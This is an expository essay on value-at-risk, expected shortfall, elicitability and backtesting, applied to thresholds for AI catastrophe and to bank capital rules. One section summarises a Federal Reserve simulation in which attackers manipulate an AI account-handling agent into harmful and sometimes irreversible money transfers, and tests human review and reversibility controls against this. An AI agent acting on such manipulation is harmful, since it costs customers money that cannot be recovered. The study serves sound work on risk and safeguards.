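VaR limits also restrict the total, though more weakly. If each of two systems has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its limit, the pair has at most a 2% chance of exceeding the sum of the limits. The sum of the two systems' 99% VaRs is therefore an upper bound on the 98% VaR of the pair. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017) proved in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing* that a special form of subadditivity holds for a family of measures that includes VaR and ES. A regulator of 20 developers who wanted a 99% VaR limit for the industry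 could set each developer's limit at the 99.95% level. But this level depends on the number of pieces, so the regulator would have to change it every time a developer split a model in two. The regulator would also still learn nothing about the size of losses beyond the limit.

Some researchers think subadditivity is the wrong requirement for a capital rule. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues point out that when two insurers merge, a subadditive rule can let them hold less capital than before, which may increase the losses that their capital doesn't cover. Suppose two firms each have an independent 2% chance of losing $1,000 and hold capital equal to their 99% ES, which is $1,000. Together they hold $2,000 and can always pay. After a merger, the rule requires only $1,040, so if both losses occur in the same year, the merged firm is $960 short. Dhaene and colleagues propose a further condition to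 prevent this, and VaR satisfies it at a suitable level. The objection is a good one for insurers, but it applies to capital that a merger releases. A limit on deaths releases no money when two AI developers merge, and a regulator can keep the overall limit the same or reduce it.

### A simulated AI agent under both measures

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve System, compares the two measures for a single AI agent that handles customers' accounts. The paper simulates 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 steps at which the agent could cause harm. An attacker manipulates the agent in about 3% of sessions. During an attack, the chance of a financially harmful action rises from 0.4% to 18% per step, and the company becomes less able to detect and reverse the damage. A few harmful actions are irreversible transfers, with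 a median size of $80,000.

Without safeguards, the 99% VaR is about $17,000 per session and the 99% ES about $166,000. Nagaraj and Lee add two safeguards in equal measure: human review of the agent's actions, and controls that make actions easier to reverse and limit their reach. With enough of both, VaR drops below the company's limit of $2,500, but ES levels off above it. Review makes irreversible transfers rarer, but those that get through cost as much as before. A company that used VaR would approve this agent, while one that used ES would have to remove its ability to make such transfers.

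The paper stresses that its parameters are illustrative, so the gap between the figures is not an estimate for any real agent. The comparison is also stronger evidence against VaR than for choosing ES over expected harm. The average loss without safeguards is $1,775 per session, and 100 times that is $177,500, only slightly more than the ES. A suitably low limit on expected harm would probably have ruled out the agent too.

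Measuring risk per session is one way of splitting it. In the simulation, review alone never reduces the chance of an irreversible transfer below about 0.066% per session. That is far too small to affect a 99% VaR for one session, but at that rate a company with a million sessions a year would have about 660 such transfers.

Nagaraj and Lee also simulated fleets of agents, counting only losses that the company could recover. At the 99% level, a single agent needed $2,245 of cover. A fleet of 256 independent agents needed $153 per agent, while a fleet of 256 agents running on the same underlying model needed $782 per agent. The shared-model fleet thus needed about a third as much cover per agent as a single agent, although Nagaraj and Lee say that a fleet on one model earns no credit for diversification. Their claim is strictly true only if all the agents fail together.

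### Harm without a buffer or a common unit

Nagaraj and Lee argue that translation invariance fails for AI agents because safeguards, which take the place of bank capital, do not cancel a fixed amount of harm. In their simulation, the first units of review capacity reduced the 99% VaR by $4,056 each, and the last by $589. They replace the axiom with a weaker one, adapted from work on cash flows whose future value is uncertain, that allows a unit of safeguards to offset less than a unit of harm.

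This is a sound objection to reading a risk figure as the amount of safeguards a company needs, but it doesn't show that ES is the wrong measure of the harm that remains once the safeguards are in place. An analyst can estimate the distribution of that remaining harm, apply ES to it and compare the result with a limit, without assuming any offsetting. Nagaraj and Lee's own test of whether an agent is acceptable uses the ES of its losses after review and other controls.

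They also drop positive homogeneity, arguing that doubling the number of agents can more than double the harm once human reviewers have too much to check. But the axiom is about doubling the loss in every outcome, not doubling the number of agents. If the larger fleet overwhelms its reviewers, the analyst should estimate a worse distribution of harm for it, and ES will reflect that.

Risk is harder to measure when an AI system can do several kinds of harm at once. An agent might leak medical records, lose money and break a law in the same session, and there is no accepted rate for converting leaked records into dollars. Nagaraj and Lee therefore use a set-valued risk measure, which mathematicians developed for markets where traders hold several assets and pay to exchange them. It returns every combination of safeguards that would make the system acceptable, rather than a single number. In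 the simulation, the two safeguards each ranged from zero to three units, and 53% of the combinations were acceptable. Against an attacker 1.5 times as strong, the share fell to 38%. With less than about one unit of review, no amount of the other safeguard was enough. A single risk score can't show this because it covers only one combination.

A simpler approach, which is often enough for a threshold, is to set a separate limit for each kind of harm. California's definition already does something similar by listing casualties and property damage as alternatives. Nagaraj and Lee's test has separate ES limits for money, data and compliance, plus a cap on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. Each ES limit remains coherent within its own unit. With separate limits, a regulator can determine whether each system passes, which is all a threshold has to establish, but not whether a system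 that risks more deaths is worse than one that risks more money.

### Sensitivity to a single observation

The strongest statistical case for VaR comes from Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They point out that an analyst has to estimate the distribution of losses from data and apply the risk measure to that estimate, not to the true distribution, so the two steps need to be judged together.

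They began with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives from the French bank Société Générale. Its 99% VaR and 99% ES were close, at $8.887 million and $9.291 million. They then added one more scenario and varied the size of its loss. VaR barely moved, however large the loss was, while ES kept rising with it. ES averages the worst 1% of losses, which here is about ten scenarios, so adding a single loss of $20 million raises it by roughly 12%.

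Cont and colleagues proved that the conflict is general. They call an estimate robust if a small change in the distribution of losses can cause only a small change in the estimate. VaR and ES both average quantiles, and a measure of this kind is coherent exactly when it never gives a worse outcome less weight than a milder one. A coherent measure of this kind must therefore give weight to the most extreme losses, so its estimates from historical data are not robust. Averaging VaR over a range of levels that stops short of 100% restores robustness but loses subadditivity.

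The estimation method matters as much as the measure. If the analyst fits a normal curve to the data instead of using the historical losses directly, the sensitivity of both VaR and ES grows with the square of the added loss, so VaR loses its advantage. Cont and colleagues also concede that requiring robustness against every small change is restrictive, since even an ordinary average fails this test. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) found that robustness also has a drawback, because robust measures always allow pathological financial positions, which the paper calls "Good Deals".

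For AI catastrophes, this kind of robustness is mostly a fault, because a threshold for catastrophic risk is meant to distinguish systems that a robust measure has to treat as nearly the same. A change in the distribution counts as small if little probability moves, almost regardless of how far it moves. In the three-outcome example, if the one in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is replaced with the same chance of another 100-death incident, the two distributions are almost identical by this standard. The 99% VaR stays at 100 deaths, while the 99% ES falls from 100,090 to 100.

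This sensitivity is still a problem in practice when experts disagree about the extreme tail. If one expert puts the chance of the million-death outcome at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 10,000, the 99% ES is 100,090 deaths under the first estimate and about 10,100 under the second. With a limit of 50,000 deaths, whether the system passes would depend on which expert's estimate is used.

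## Elicitability and why expected shortfall lacks it

Two experts who put the chance of a million-death disaster at one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 could settle their disagreement by recording their forecasts each year and scoring them against what happened. Scoring works for VaR, but no scoring system reliably rewards an expert for reporting the true ES over any other number. Critics of the banks' move from VaR to ES took this to mean that nobody could check ES forecasts at all.

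### Scoring rules

A scoring rule S(x, y) gives the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty over many periods ranks first. Forecasters who know the rule will report whichever x minimises the expected penalty, E[S(x, L)], so the rule determines which feature of the distribution they report.

With squared error, (x − y)², the best report is the mean, because

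E[(x − L)²] = (x − E(L))² + a term that does not depend on x.

In the three-outcome example, that is 1,001 deaths. The Brier score is squared error applied to an event that either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). The mean of y is the probability of the event, so the best report is that probability. A regulator could use the Brier score to evaluate forecasts of exceedance probability.

For a quantile, the usual rule is the pinball loss:

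S(x, y) = (1−α)(x − y) if y ≤ x, and α(y − x) if y > x.

At the 99% level, the penalty is 0.01 for each death by which the forecast is too high and 0.99 for each death by which it is too low. Raising the forecast slightly therefore increases the penalty in years when the loss is below it and reduces the penalty by 99 times as much in years when the loss is above it. These effects balance on average when the loss stays below the forecast 99% of the time, so the 99% VaR is the forecast with the lowest expected penalty.

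The wrong scoring rule can rank uninformed forecasters above an informed one. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. One knew the true process and reported the correct mean each day, one always said 5, and one always said 0.05. The informed forecaster won easily under squared error. But the forecaster who always said 0.05 narrowly came first under absolute error, |x − y|, and the one who always said 5 came first under relative error.

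Absolute error would be a particularly bad choice for rare harms because the forecast that minimizes the average penalty is the median, which is zero for any system that is harmless in most years. In the three-outcome example, a developer who always forecast zero deaths would have an average penalty of 1,001, while an analyst who reported the true mean would average about 1,998.

A scoring rule is strictly consistent for a risk measure if, for every distribution in a stated class, only the measure's true value minimises the expected penalty. A measure is elicitable if such a rule exists. The mean and the expectiles are elicitable, and so is VaR where the quantile is unique. Where several reported values tie for the lowest expected penalty, Kou and Peng take the smallest.

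### Why expected shortfall fails

If a risk measure is elicitable and two distributions have the same value of it, any mixture of them must have that value too. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two distributions the loss comes from. The expected penalty for any reported value is then the average of its expected penalties under the two distributions, so a value that minimizes the expected penalty under both also minimizes it under the mixture.

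The mean passes this test, and so does VaR when the quantiles are unique. ES fails it, as an example at the 50% level shows:

- A certain loss of 1 has an ES of 1.
- A loss of 2 with probability 0.25, and otherwise 0, also has an ES of 1, because the worst half of outcomes is split equally between 2 and 0.
- Their equal mixture is a loss of 2 with probability 0.125, a loss of 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0. Its worst half has an average of (0.125 × 2 + 0.375 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.25.

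If a scoring rule elicited ES, the best report for the mixture would be 1, but the mixture's ES is 1.25. So no scoring rule can elicit ES for a class that contains all three distributions. The same construction works at the 99% level if one distribution is a certain loss of 100 deaths and the other is a 0.5% chance of 200 deaths. Both have an ES of 100, and their equal mixture has an ES of 125.

ES fails because the tail starts at a different loss in each distribution. At the 50% level, the VaR is 1 for the certain loss and 0 for the gamble. Mixing them changes which outcomes make up the worst half, and the zeros that lowered the gamble's ES drop out of the tail. If two distributions have the same ES and the same unique VaR, their mixtures keep both values.

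Weber published a proof that ES is not elicitable in 2006, but few people in finance noticed until Gneiting's paper appeared in a journal in 2011. Gneiting's theorem shows that ES is not elicitable for any class of distributions that includes all those with finitely many outcomes. He thought this might partly explain why there was so little research on evaluating ES forecasts.

### Scoring VaR and expected shortfall together

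The trouble comes from not knowing where the tail starts, so one remedy is to make forecasters report that too. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2014) proposed a rule that scores a VaR forecast and an ES forecast as a pair. The rule works only if ES is less than some fixed multiple of VaR. This condition is mild for trading losses, but it fails for a rare catastrophe with a VaR of zero, because any multiple of zero is still zero. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) removed the restriction by proving that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions, chiefly a finite mean and a unique quantile.

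They found a whole family of suitable rules. For positive ES, one of the simplest is

S(v, e, x) = [v + max(x − v, 0)/(1−α)] / e + log e,

where v is the VaR forecast, e is the ES forecast and x is now the actual loss. Two steps show that the true pair minimises its expected value.

For any fixed e, only the expression in square brackets depends on v, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for ES minimises its expected value. The best v is therefore the true VaR, and the minimum of the expected bracket is the true ES.

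Second, put that minimum into the rule, which leaves

ES/e + log e.

The derivative with respect to e is (e − ES)/e², which is negative when e is below ES and positive when e is above it, so the expression is lowest at e = ES.

Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017) derived this rule for investment returns in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*. They showed that, if VaR and ES are both losses, it is essentially the only rule in the family for which the difference between two forecasters' scores doesn't depend on the unit. Switching from dollars to cents, for example, adds the same constant to both scores.

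The two experts could use this rule. Both agree on a 99% VaR of 100 deaths, but their ES forecasts are 100,090 and about 10,100. If the first expert is right, their expected scores are about 12.5 and 19.1, respectively. If the second is right, the scores are about 11.6 and 10.2. In both cases the expert who is right has the lower expected score, and understating ES tenfold raises the score much more than overstating it tenfold.

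The rule still doesn't always favour caution. If both forecasters have the correct VaR, one who reports a third of the true ES scores better than one who reports ten times the true ES. A regulator who cared mainly about understated risk would need to look at the direction of the errors as well as the score.

Kou and Peng object that a better score for the pair doesn't imply a better forecast of ES, and the three-outcome example confirms this. Suppose one forecaster reports the correct VaR of 100 deaths but an ES of 50,000, about half the true figure. Another reports the correct ES but a VaR of 100,000. The first has the better (lower) expected score, about 12.8 against 13.4, despite getting ES wrong. But the second forecaster has badly misjudged the shape of the tail, and a correct ES from such a model is largely luck. The objection matters most to a regulator who intends to use only the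 ES figure from the model.

### Which measures are elicitable on their own

Several theorems identify which risk measures are elicitable on their own, and their results differ because they impose different conditions. All of them assume that the measure depends only on the probability distribution of the loss.

Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, studied coherent measures, as Bellini and Bignozzi later did. Kou and Peng did not require subadditivity. Their central condition is that if three losses always rise and fall together, blending the third into each of the other two must not reverse which of those two is riskier. With their other axioms, this implies that the risk of a sum of losses that move together is the sum of their risks. Liu and Wang considered measures that depend only on the tail.

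| Conditions besides elicitability | Measures that remain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Expectiles with τ of at least 1/2, including the mean | Ziegel; Bellini and Bignozzi |
| Monotonicity, continuity, and additivity for losses that move together | VaR, including median shortfall, and the mean | Kou and Peng |
| Dependence on the tail only, monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and a continuity condition | VaR | Liu and Wang |
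| Dependence on the tail only, and coherence | The worst case | Liu and Wang |

The last row is a problem for a legislature that wants a coherent, elicitable measure of the tail alone, because a limit on the worst case would ban almost everything. Expectiles avoid this problem by taking harmless years into account. Fernandes and colleagues prefer them to VaR and ES partly because an expectile uses all of the data and responds to both the probability and the size of bad outcomes.

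Acerbi and Szekely rightly object that expectiles can give credit for diversification where none exists. Suppose one AI system has a 2% chance per year of killing 100 people. A second has a 1% chance of killing another 100, but only in years when the first also fails, so it never offsets harm from the first. The expectiles at τ = 0.99 are about 67 deaths for the first system and 50 for the second, but only about 101 for the pair. The 99% ES is 100 for each system and 200 for both, so it correctly gives no credit for diversification.

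Median shortfall and the mean are both elicitable, but each has a drawback as a measure of tail risk. Median shortfall, like VaR, doesn't reflect the size of the largest losses, and the mean can be the same for frequent small harms as for rare large ones.

A regulator willing to collect two numbers can choose from more tail risk measures. ES is the mean of the tail distribution, and the mean is elicitable. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this by proving that applying other elicitable measures to the tail gives a measure that is elicitable together with the quantile where the tail begins, provided that the scoring rule meets a further condition. The expectile of the tail is one example.

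### Does backtesting require elicitability?

The argument against ES in regulation has three premises: ES is not elicitable, a measure that is not elicitable cannot be backtested, and regulators should not rely on a measure they cannot backtest. The first is a theorem, and people on both sides of the debate broadly accept the third. According to *General properties of backtestable statistics* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2017), the international association of insurance supervisors chose VaR for its capital standard partly because ES lacked a backtest.

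Acerbi and Szekely's 2014 paper disputes the second premise. A backtest usually checks whether one model's forecasts are compatible with the losses that followed, and a scoring rule can't test this because its scores have no absolute scale. In the experts' example, a perfect forecast for the more dangerous system has an expected score of 12.5, while a tenfold overstatement for the safer one has an expected score of 11.6. The worse forecast gets the lower, and therefore better, score because its system is safer, so scores are meaningful only for comparing forecasts of the same losses.

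Banks' practice supports this view. VaR is elicitable, but their standard VaR backtest counts exceptions and does not use the pinball loss. Statisticians also routinely test forecasts of variance, which, like ES, is not elicitable. Acerbi and Szekely then built three backtests for ES, and in most of their simulations at least one detected understated risk more often than the standard VaR test did.

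Acerbi and Szekely's 2017 paper partly qualifies this position. It proposes a strict definition of a backtest as a function of only the forecast and the outcome. The function's expected value must rise with the forecast and be zero only when the forecast is correct. Any measure with such a function is elicitable, so ES, which is not elicitable, cannot be backtested by this definition. But the paper shows that ES has a close substitute for such a function, which also uses the VaR forecast. An error in the VaR forecast can only make the reported ES look too low, so the test is conservative for a regulator looking for understated risk.

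Kou and Peng accept that tests involving ES exist but call them indirect, because these tests assess the whole tail or several quantities at once. If a model fails, the regulator can't tell whether its ES figure was wrong or something else was. This description is fair, but it is a weaker objection than the claim that ES can't be backtested. A regulator who finds that a company's model of the tail is wrong has enough reason to distrust the ES figure it produces.

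Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, concede that elicitability is irrelevant to checking a single model. They argue that regulators should also compare models, and that elicitability is crucial for this. A bank whose model fails a traditional backtest may have to fall back on the regulator's standard method, which could be worse. A traditional backtest can also pass a crude model when a better one is available. In their simulation, the average return changes daily. One method uses each day's average, and the other uses only the long-run distribution. Traditional tests tend to accept the cruder method because its forecasts are reasonable given the information it uses.

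A comparative backtest scores the bank's model and the standard method on the same losses. The regulator must then decide who bears the burden of proof. Under the lenient version, the bank passes unless the data show that its model is worse than the standard method. Under the strict version, it passes only if the data show that its model is better. When data are scarce, almost every model passes the lenient version and almost none passes the strict one.

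Each side is right about a different task, and AI regulators may face both tasks. A regulator can check whether a developer's ES estimate is compatible with observed harm even though ES isn't elicitable, but choosing between that estimate and an outside evaluator's for the same model requires elicitability unless the regulator collects more than the ES figure. It could also ask for VaR and use the joint rule, or ask for the whole distribution, which Gneiting considers the ideal form of forecast. The regulator could then compare the distributions with an existing scoring rule and calculate ES from the one that scored best. No scoring rule could compare two developers who each forecast harm from their own model, because they would be predicting different losses.

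Scoring rules are also meant to encourage honest reports, but they do so only if the forecaster cares about the score. A developer whose licence depends on reporting a low ES gains much more from a low figure than from a good score.

### Rare harm

For the harms that most worry governments, the theoretical problem largely disappears. If the chance of any harm is at most 1−α, ES is simply expected harm divided by 1−α, and the mean is elicitable. Gneiting shows that a one-to-one transformation of an elicitable measure is elicitable too. A suitable rule for an ES forecast e is

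S(e, x) = ((1−α)e − x)².

The counterexample doesn't apply here, because one of the two distributions it mixes is a loss that is certain to occur, and a mixture of two rare harms is always rare. Kou and Peng's objection to the joint rule doesn't hold here either. If everyone agrees that harm is rare enough for the VaR to be zero, the forecasters differ only in their ES, so the joint rule ranks them on ES alone. If the regulator is wrong and harm is more common than 1−α, the squared-error rule elicits a figure higher than the true ES, which is an error on the safe side.

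The regulator would still have to choose a rule, and different rules can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Suppose a system either kills a million people in a given year or does no harm, and the two experts again put the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Their 99% ES forecasts are 100,000 and 10,000 deaths. If the true chance were one in 2,500, then in the long run the second expert would score better than the first under the squared-error rule but worse under the joint rule.

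The main difficulty is the length of the record needed. Under the joint rule, each year without a disaster gives the second expert an advantage of about 2.3 points, while one disaster gives the first an advantage of about 9,000, enough to offset nearly 3,900 years without one. Even if the first expert's estimate is exactly right, 50 years will probably pass without a disaster, leaving the second expert ahead.

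## How banks backtest value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A trading desk gains or loses money every working day, so a bank can compare its daily forecasts with about 250 outcomes a year and learn about its trading risks much faster than anyone learns about disasters. The Basel Committee uses this record to decide whether a bank may rely on its own risk model, though the Committee's standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. The Committee now bases capital requirements on ES but still tests the models on VaR.

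### The move from VaR to ES

The Basel Committee first let banks use their own models to set trading capital in 1996. Banks had to hold at least three times their ten-day 99% VaR. In the 2007–2009 financial crisis, most banks' trading losses were well above the minimum capital under these rules. The Committee proposed replacing VaR with ES in 2012, mainly because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile. It adopted the change in 2016 and revised it in 2019.

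Under the capital rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank calculates ES every day at the 97.5% level. For normally distributed losses, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33 (Nolde and Ziegel, 2016, *Elicitability and backtesting*). Switching from VaR to ES therefore raises the capital requirement noticeably only when the tail is fatter than normal. The bank starts from losses over ten days and scales the result up for positions that take longer to sell, using horizons of up to 120 days. It must also calibrate ES to the 12-month period that would have been worst for its current portfolio, using a record that goes back at least to 2007.

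The Committee's start date was January 2023, and the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all missed it. In 2025 the European Commission postponed its rules until January 2027. British regulators chose the same date for most of their rules but proposed delaying those on banks' own models until January 2028. American regulators published a proposal in 2023 and began rewriting it after banks strongly opposed it. On those timetables, large banks in all three places are still using VaR-based capital rules in late 2026.

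### Counting exceptions

The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the standard test. The bank forecasts its 99% VaR for the next trading day, then compares the forecast with two results. The actual result is the day's profit or loss, excluding fees and commissions. The hypothetical result is what the bank would have gained or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions all day. A loss larger than the forecast is an exception. The bank counts exceptions over the past 12 months separately for each result and reports the higher count. A day also counts as an exception if the forecast or the result is missing.

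The hypothetical result is the cleaner test of the model because it excludes trading during the day, which can cause losses the model was not built to predict. The actual result includes that trading, so it can show that the bank's trading is more volatile than its model implies. The test uses one-day forecasts because a large bank's positions change too much over ten days for a ten-day comparison to be meaningful.

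A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and multiplies its modelled capital requirement by 1.50. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises in steps from 1.70 to 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00, a third higher than in the green zone, and the supervisor may forbid the model.

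The first step is sized to correct a forecast that covers only 98% of days, as five exceptions in 250 days suggest. For normally distributed losses, the 99% quantile is about 1.14 times the 98% quantile, and 1.50 times 1.14 is about 1.70. Fatter tails would require a larger correction, which the Committee took into account when it set the other steps.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* includes this test's error rates, which the table below groups by zone.

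| Share of days the "99%" VaR really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank with a perfect model will therefore land in the amber zone about one year in nine, while a bank whose VaR covers only 98% of days has a 44% chance of staying green. For normally distributed losses, the 97% quantile is 1.88 standard deviations and the 99% quantile is 2.33, so a bank that reported its 97% quantile as its 99% VaR would understate its VaR by almost a fifth. It would still have about a one in eight chance of a green result.

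The Basel Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off makes both kinds of error rare. *Application guidance*, an earlier version of the Committee's guidance, accepts that the test has limited power to tell good models from bad ones, but defends it as better than relying entirely on supervisors' judgement. In the middle zone, the higher multiplier applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound.

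### Clustering and one-sided tests

Statisticians call this kind of test a coverage test. If each VaR forecast is correct given everything known at the time, every day has a 1% chance of an exception regardless of what happened before, so the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. Nolde and Ziegel note that this requires almost no assumptions about the losses.

The Basel count ignores whether exceptions cluster. Suppose a bank forecasts the same VaR in calm and turbulent markets, and has four exceptions in one week of turbulence and none in the rest of the year. It stays green, although anyone watching the market that week could have seen that the forecast was too low. In 1998, Christoffersen proposed a stricter condition, that the chance of an exception should be 1% every day, given the information available. Tests of this condition check whether recent exceptions or the level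 of the forecast help to predict the next exception.

The Basel test is also one-sided. A bank that overstates its VaR has too few exceptions and passes, which suits a regulator concerned only about too little capital. Nolde and Ziegel stress that passing means only that the data were not bad enough to reject the model, not that the model is correct, and passing is easy with 250 observations. They suggest that a more prudent regulator would reverse the test and presume that the VaR is too low until the data show otherwise.

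### Capital from one measure, tests of another

Each trading desk must also have no more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year and no more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. If it exceeds either limit, it loses the right to use its own model, and the bank must calculate the desk's capital with a standard formula set by regulators. The desk must pass a separate test that compares the model's profits and losses with those from the bank's own valuations.

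These limits are loose, since a correct model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions. By the Committee's error rates, a desk whose "99%" VaR covers only 95% of days has about a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12.

Testing VaR at 97.5% and 99% checks two points in the tail that ES averages, but nothing beyond the second point. Suppose a desk has a 97.5% VaR of $8 million and a 99% VaR of $10 million, and losses between the two average $9 million. The 97.5% ES is $10.2 million if losses above $10 million average $12 million, and $29.4 million if they average $60 million. The expected number of exceptions is the same in both cases, so a model could understate ES by about two-thirds and still pass as often as a correct one. The older Basel guidance told supervisors to worry more about losses far above the forecast, but left the response to their discretion.

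The Committee probably accepted this weakness for practical reasons. Its older guidance recommends counting exceptions because the method is simple and needs few assumptions. Tests of ES were less settled. According to Oestmann and Dickhaus, many need restrictive models of the losses, work only for a sample size fixed in advance, or have error rates that are accurate only in very large samples. The ES that determines capital is also hard to test because it describes a stressed year and horizons of ten days or more. In a calm year, nearly every loss should be far below it even if the model is poor. A bank would have to calculate a separate one-day ES under current conditions for the test.

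### Direct tests of expected shortfall

Suppose a bank forecasts VaR and ES each day. For a given day, x is the loss, z is the VaR forecast and r is the ES forecast. Over T days, N is the number of exceptions, meaning days on which x exceeds z.

The tests that Acerbi and Szekely proposed in 2014 compare the losses on exception days with the ES forecasts for those days. One of them looks only at size:

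Z₁ = 1 − (1/N) × (sum of x/r over the exceptions).

Z₁ is zero if exceptions are on average as large as the ES forecast, and negative if they are larger. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) explains that this test comes after a test of the VaR forecasts. This order is necessary because Z₁ does not measure the number of exceptions and is undefined when there are none.

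Another of their tests combines number and size by dividing by the expected number of exceptions instead of the actual number:

Z₂ = 1 − (sum of x/r over the exceptions) / (T(1−α)).

At the 97.5% level, a bank expects 6.25 exceptions in 250 days. If it has ten and each loss equals the ES forecast, Z₁ is zero and Z₂ is −0.6. If it has five and each loss is twice the ES forecast, Z₁ is −1 and Z₂ is again −0.6. So Z₂ can detect exceptions that are too frequent or too large, but a regulator can't tell from Z₂ alone which problem occurred. A third test by Acerbi and Szekely checks the shape of the whole forecast distribution by ranking each loss within it.

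A rough calculation for normally distributed losses illustrates the advantage that Acerbi and Szekely found for Z₂ over the Basel VaR test. With a correct model and 250 days of data, Z₂ falls below about −0.7 one year in 20. Suppose a regulator rejects models at that point, and true volatility is 13% higher than the bank's model assumes, which turns a 99% VaR into a 98% VaR. The regulator would reject the model about half the time. Rejecting models with six or more VaR exceptions, which has a similar false alarm rate, would catch the error about 38% of the time. Z₂ is a useful improvement, but with one year of data it would still miss this serious error about half the time.

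An older test by McNeil and Frey averages (x − r)/σ over the exceptions, where σ is the day's forecast volatility. Dividing by volatility stops a few turbulent weeks from dominating the result. Nolde and Ziegel show that this test and the Basel count are both closely related to a general procedure that weights forecast errors by information available beforehand and checks whether they average zero.

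Z₁, Z₂ and McNeil and Frey's test use the VaR forecast to decide which days count, so an error in VaR can distort the verdict on ES. In the test from Acerbi and Szekely's 2017 paper, such an error can only make the verdict stricter. That test averages a different quantity:

r − z − max(x − z, 0)/(1−α).

If the VaR forecast is correct, the test statistic's expected value is the ES forecast, r, minus the true ES, which is zero when r is correct and negative when r is too low. An incorrect VaR forecast lowers the expected value further, because the true VaR minimizes the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for ES.

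The distortion is small when the VaR is nearly right. Nolde and Ziegel prove that it is at most

(α − F(z))/(1−α) × (true VaR − z).

Both factors shrink as z approaches the true VaR. For normally distributed losses at the 97.5% level, a VaR forecast that is 10% too low makes a correct ES forecast look only about 2% too low.

A bank that estimates its model from limited data will make some errors even if its method is sound, and a backtest that ignores these errors can misjudge the model. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) develops expected shortfall tests that account for them when forecasters use machine learning on large sets of financial and economic data.

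### Comparing a bank's model with a standard one

A comparative backtest, which scores two sets of forecasts on the same losses, can also sort banks' models into three zones. For each day, the regulator subtracts the standard method's score from the bank's, then averages the differences and divides by the standard error of that average. The bank's model is green if it is significantly better than the standard method, red if it is significantly worse, and yellow if the difference isn't significant. In the Basel test, by contrast, a bank can be green because there is little evidence against its model.

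Nolde and Ziegel tried this on ten forecasting methods, one of which used the true process behind the simulated losses. Over 5,000 days, two methods that assumed the wrong distribution had exceptions to their 99% VaR on 1.0% of days, which is the expected rate. The correct method had them on 0.9%. The two flawed methods therefore looked slightly better by count alone, but the correct method had the best score.

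However, the rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 days of data, or four years. When Nolde and Ziegel repeated the exercise with 250 days, the perfect forecaster beat each rival on the joint VaR and ES score in roughly 70% to 85% of samples. In one sample with no turbulent period, it ranked last of the ten forecasters because it had allowed for turbulence that didn't occur. A crude model based on the normal distribution, which made no such allowance, ranked first.

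This backtesting method works much better on a long record. Nolde and Ziegel also scored six methods on 10,920 days of the NASDAQ share index, ending in 2016. For the 99% VaR, the crude normal model was in the red zone against every other method.

### Betting against the forecast

Most of these tests assume that the regulator fixes the length of the record in advance. In practice, supervisors check the results repeatedly, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Wang, Wang and Ziegel designed e-backtesting to avoid this problem. It treats the test as a series of bets against the bank's forecast, in which a large gain is evidence that the forecast is too low.

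The regulator starts with an imaginary $1. On each day the pay-off per dollar bet is

max(x − z, 0) / [(1−α)(r − z)].

The numerator is the amount by which the day's loss exceeds VaR, or zero if it does not. The denominator is what that amount would average over all days if the bank's forecasts were right. The pay-off therefore averages $1 if both forecasts are correct, and more than $1 if the ES forecast is too low. If the regulator bets a share λ of the money, the total after that day is the previous total multiplied by 1 − λ + λ × pay-off.

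Suppose the 97.5% VaR is $10 million, the ES is $12 million and λ is 1%. If the day's loss is below $10 million, the pay-off is zero and the total shrinks by 1%. A loss of $11 million has a pay-off of 20 and multiplies the total by 1.19. A loss of $15 million has a pay-off of 100 and almost doubles the total. The test therefore responds to the size of losses as well as the number of exceptions. The regulator can change λ from day to day, as long as each choice uses only past information.

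If the forecasts are correct, the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the regulator watches. The regulator can therefore check every day and act as soon as the total reaches that level. This guarantee covers every possible distribution of losses, so the $20 threshold is very cautious for ordinary ones. In simulations by Oestmann and Dickhaus with correct forecasts and normally distributed losses, the total reached $20 within 1,000 days in 0.16% of runs. For a false alarm rate of about 5%, they recommend a threshold of $3.50, which the total reached in 3.7% of runs.

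The guarantee also requires a correct VaR forecast. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows that a wrong VaR forecast raises the average pay-off above $1 even if the ES forecast is correct. In the earlier example, where VaR is 10% too low, the average pay-off rises to about $1.09, so the regulator slowly gains money even though the ES forecast is sound. This may not trouble a regulator who wants both forecasts to be correct, but it matters if the bank reports only ES.

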